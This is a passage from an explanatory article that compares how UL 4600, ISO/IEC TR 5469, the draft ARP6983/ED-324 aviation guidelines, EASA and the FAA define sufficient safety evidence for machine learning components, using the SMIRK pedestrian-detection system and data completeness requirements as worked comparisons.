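UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics and known pitfalls that the case must address. The list makes a team less likely to overlook something, which is a risk with both AMLAS and defeaters that a team writes for itself. The standard sets no pass/fail limits on performance, so a team can cover every topic and still have no external figure for an acceptable miss rate. It also covers only vehicles that drive without human supervision, which excludes driver assistance such as SMIRK.

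ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it as they are, only with additional measures, or not at all. This could help a team decide how much extra work a component needs, but two teams may classify the same network differently. The two organisations have since been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, intended to set requirements on the same subject.

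York's SACE guidance covers the whole autonomous system. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with SACE, or with a sector standard such as SOTIF, because safety is a property of the whole system. SACE can help a team support assumption A1.1, but the team still has to choose its own numbers.

### Aviation's stricter route

Aviation regulators approve a design before it carries passengers, so a team must show them how it has interpreted the rules. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe formed a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for ML in aircraft and air traffic control equipment. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, an article on the guidelines' core process, compares AMLAS with several aviation documents.

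The guidelines are late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US regulator. It was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comment that month, with a mid-September deadline, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the document as under development, and its working group's page, *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases are due six months after that, so if both dates hold, the first users will have to interpret the guidelines without these examples.

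The 2025 draft, much like AMLAS, sets objectives instead of prescribing techniques, but it limits which systems they can be used for. In aviation, a hazard analysis rates each function by how much harm its failure could do, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for no effect on safety. The draft covers only functions at level C or below, and only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Within those limits, the objectives and required evidence depend on how a failure would affect safety.

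A function like SMIRK would probably fall outside the aviation guidance. Its hazard workshop found that ghost braking can be fatal and that the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it, which in an aircraft would point to level A or B. Carmakers may use AMLAS for this kind of function. Aviation has postponed such cases rather than found better answers for them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets similar limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it initially accepts no ML components containing items at level A or B. It also does not let a team lower the level just because the component is part of a larger system. AMLAS is more flexible here, since having a clinician or a conventional backup in the system may justify looser requirements on the model.

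EASA comes closest to a rule for sufficient evidence. One of its objectives, LM-04, calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new input than in tests, called a *generalisation bound*. For a finished model tested on $n$ independent examples, one simple version, which holds with 95% confidence, is

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

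The last term would be about 0.3 percentage points if SMIRK's 208,884 verification images were independent, but it is 71 percentage points if only the three people count as independent, which makes the bound useless. EASA's objective would have required SMIRK's team to quantify its confidence, which is an improvement, but the number means little until somebody decides what counts as one independent example.

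EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect and two French partners aimed to identify concrete means of compliance with the agency's objectives for ML. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the project investigated generalisation bounds, among other subjects.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to settle details one project at a time. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and deliberately chose a function at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The company sent the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The two then agreed on what would count as showing compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper. (Darren Cofer, one of the authors who describe the case, works for Collins.)

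This determines what is sufficient for one product, with the regulator's agreement. It is less helpful to the next applicant, whose system may perform a more dangerous function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ran until September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

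### One requirement compared

Data completeness is a good test of how much each approach specifies. Every team must show that its data cover the conditions in which the model will operate, but Paterson and colleagues accept that no data set can contain every possible input from an open road.

| Guidance or project | What the team has to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The data cover the ways in which operating conditions vary | Which variations matter, and how many examples to collect |
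| SMIRK | The full range of conditions, every type of pedestrian in the ODD and distances from 10 to 100 m | How many people of each type |
| York's stop-sign example | Every viable combination of six features, such as rain and glare | Which combinations are viable, and how many images each needs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The data meet the project's own completeness requirements | What those requirements should be |
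| EASA's concept papers | The project has clearly defined its data quality requirements and checked the data against them | The definition, which EASA can question |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (2025 draft) | Data quality follows from requirements at system level | The final wording |
| FAA issue paper | How the applicant collected and selected its data | Whatever the applicant and the FAA have to agree |

The stop-sign example has the most precisely worded requirement, but a team could still easily meet it with poor data. Its six features allow 1,728 combinations, so 1,728 images could technically be enough, even if they all showed the same sign. The team in the example adds artificial images because its data contain too little heavy rain, but the requirement doesn't specify how realistic that rain has to be.

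SMIRK's wording was strong enough to expose its most serious data problem, the lack of road workers in the development data. The team had assigned the figures to the three data sets itself, and nobody outside the project had to accept that decision before testing. An applicant to EASA or the FAA would have had to describe the training data to someone who could refuse approval.
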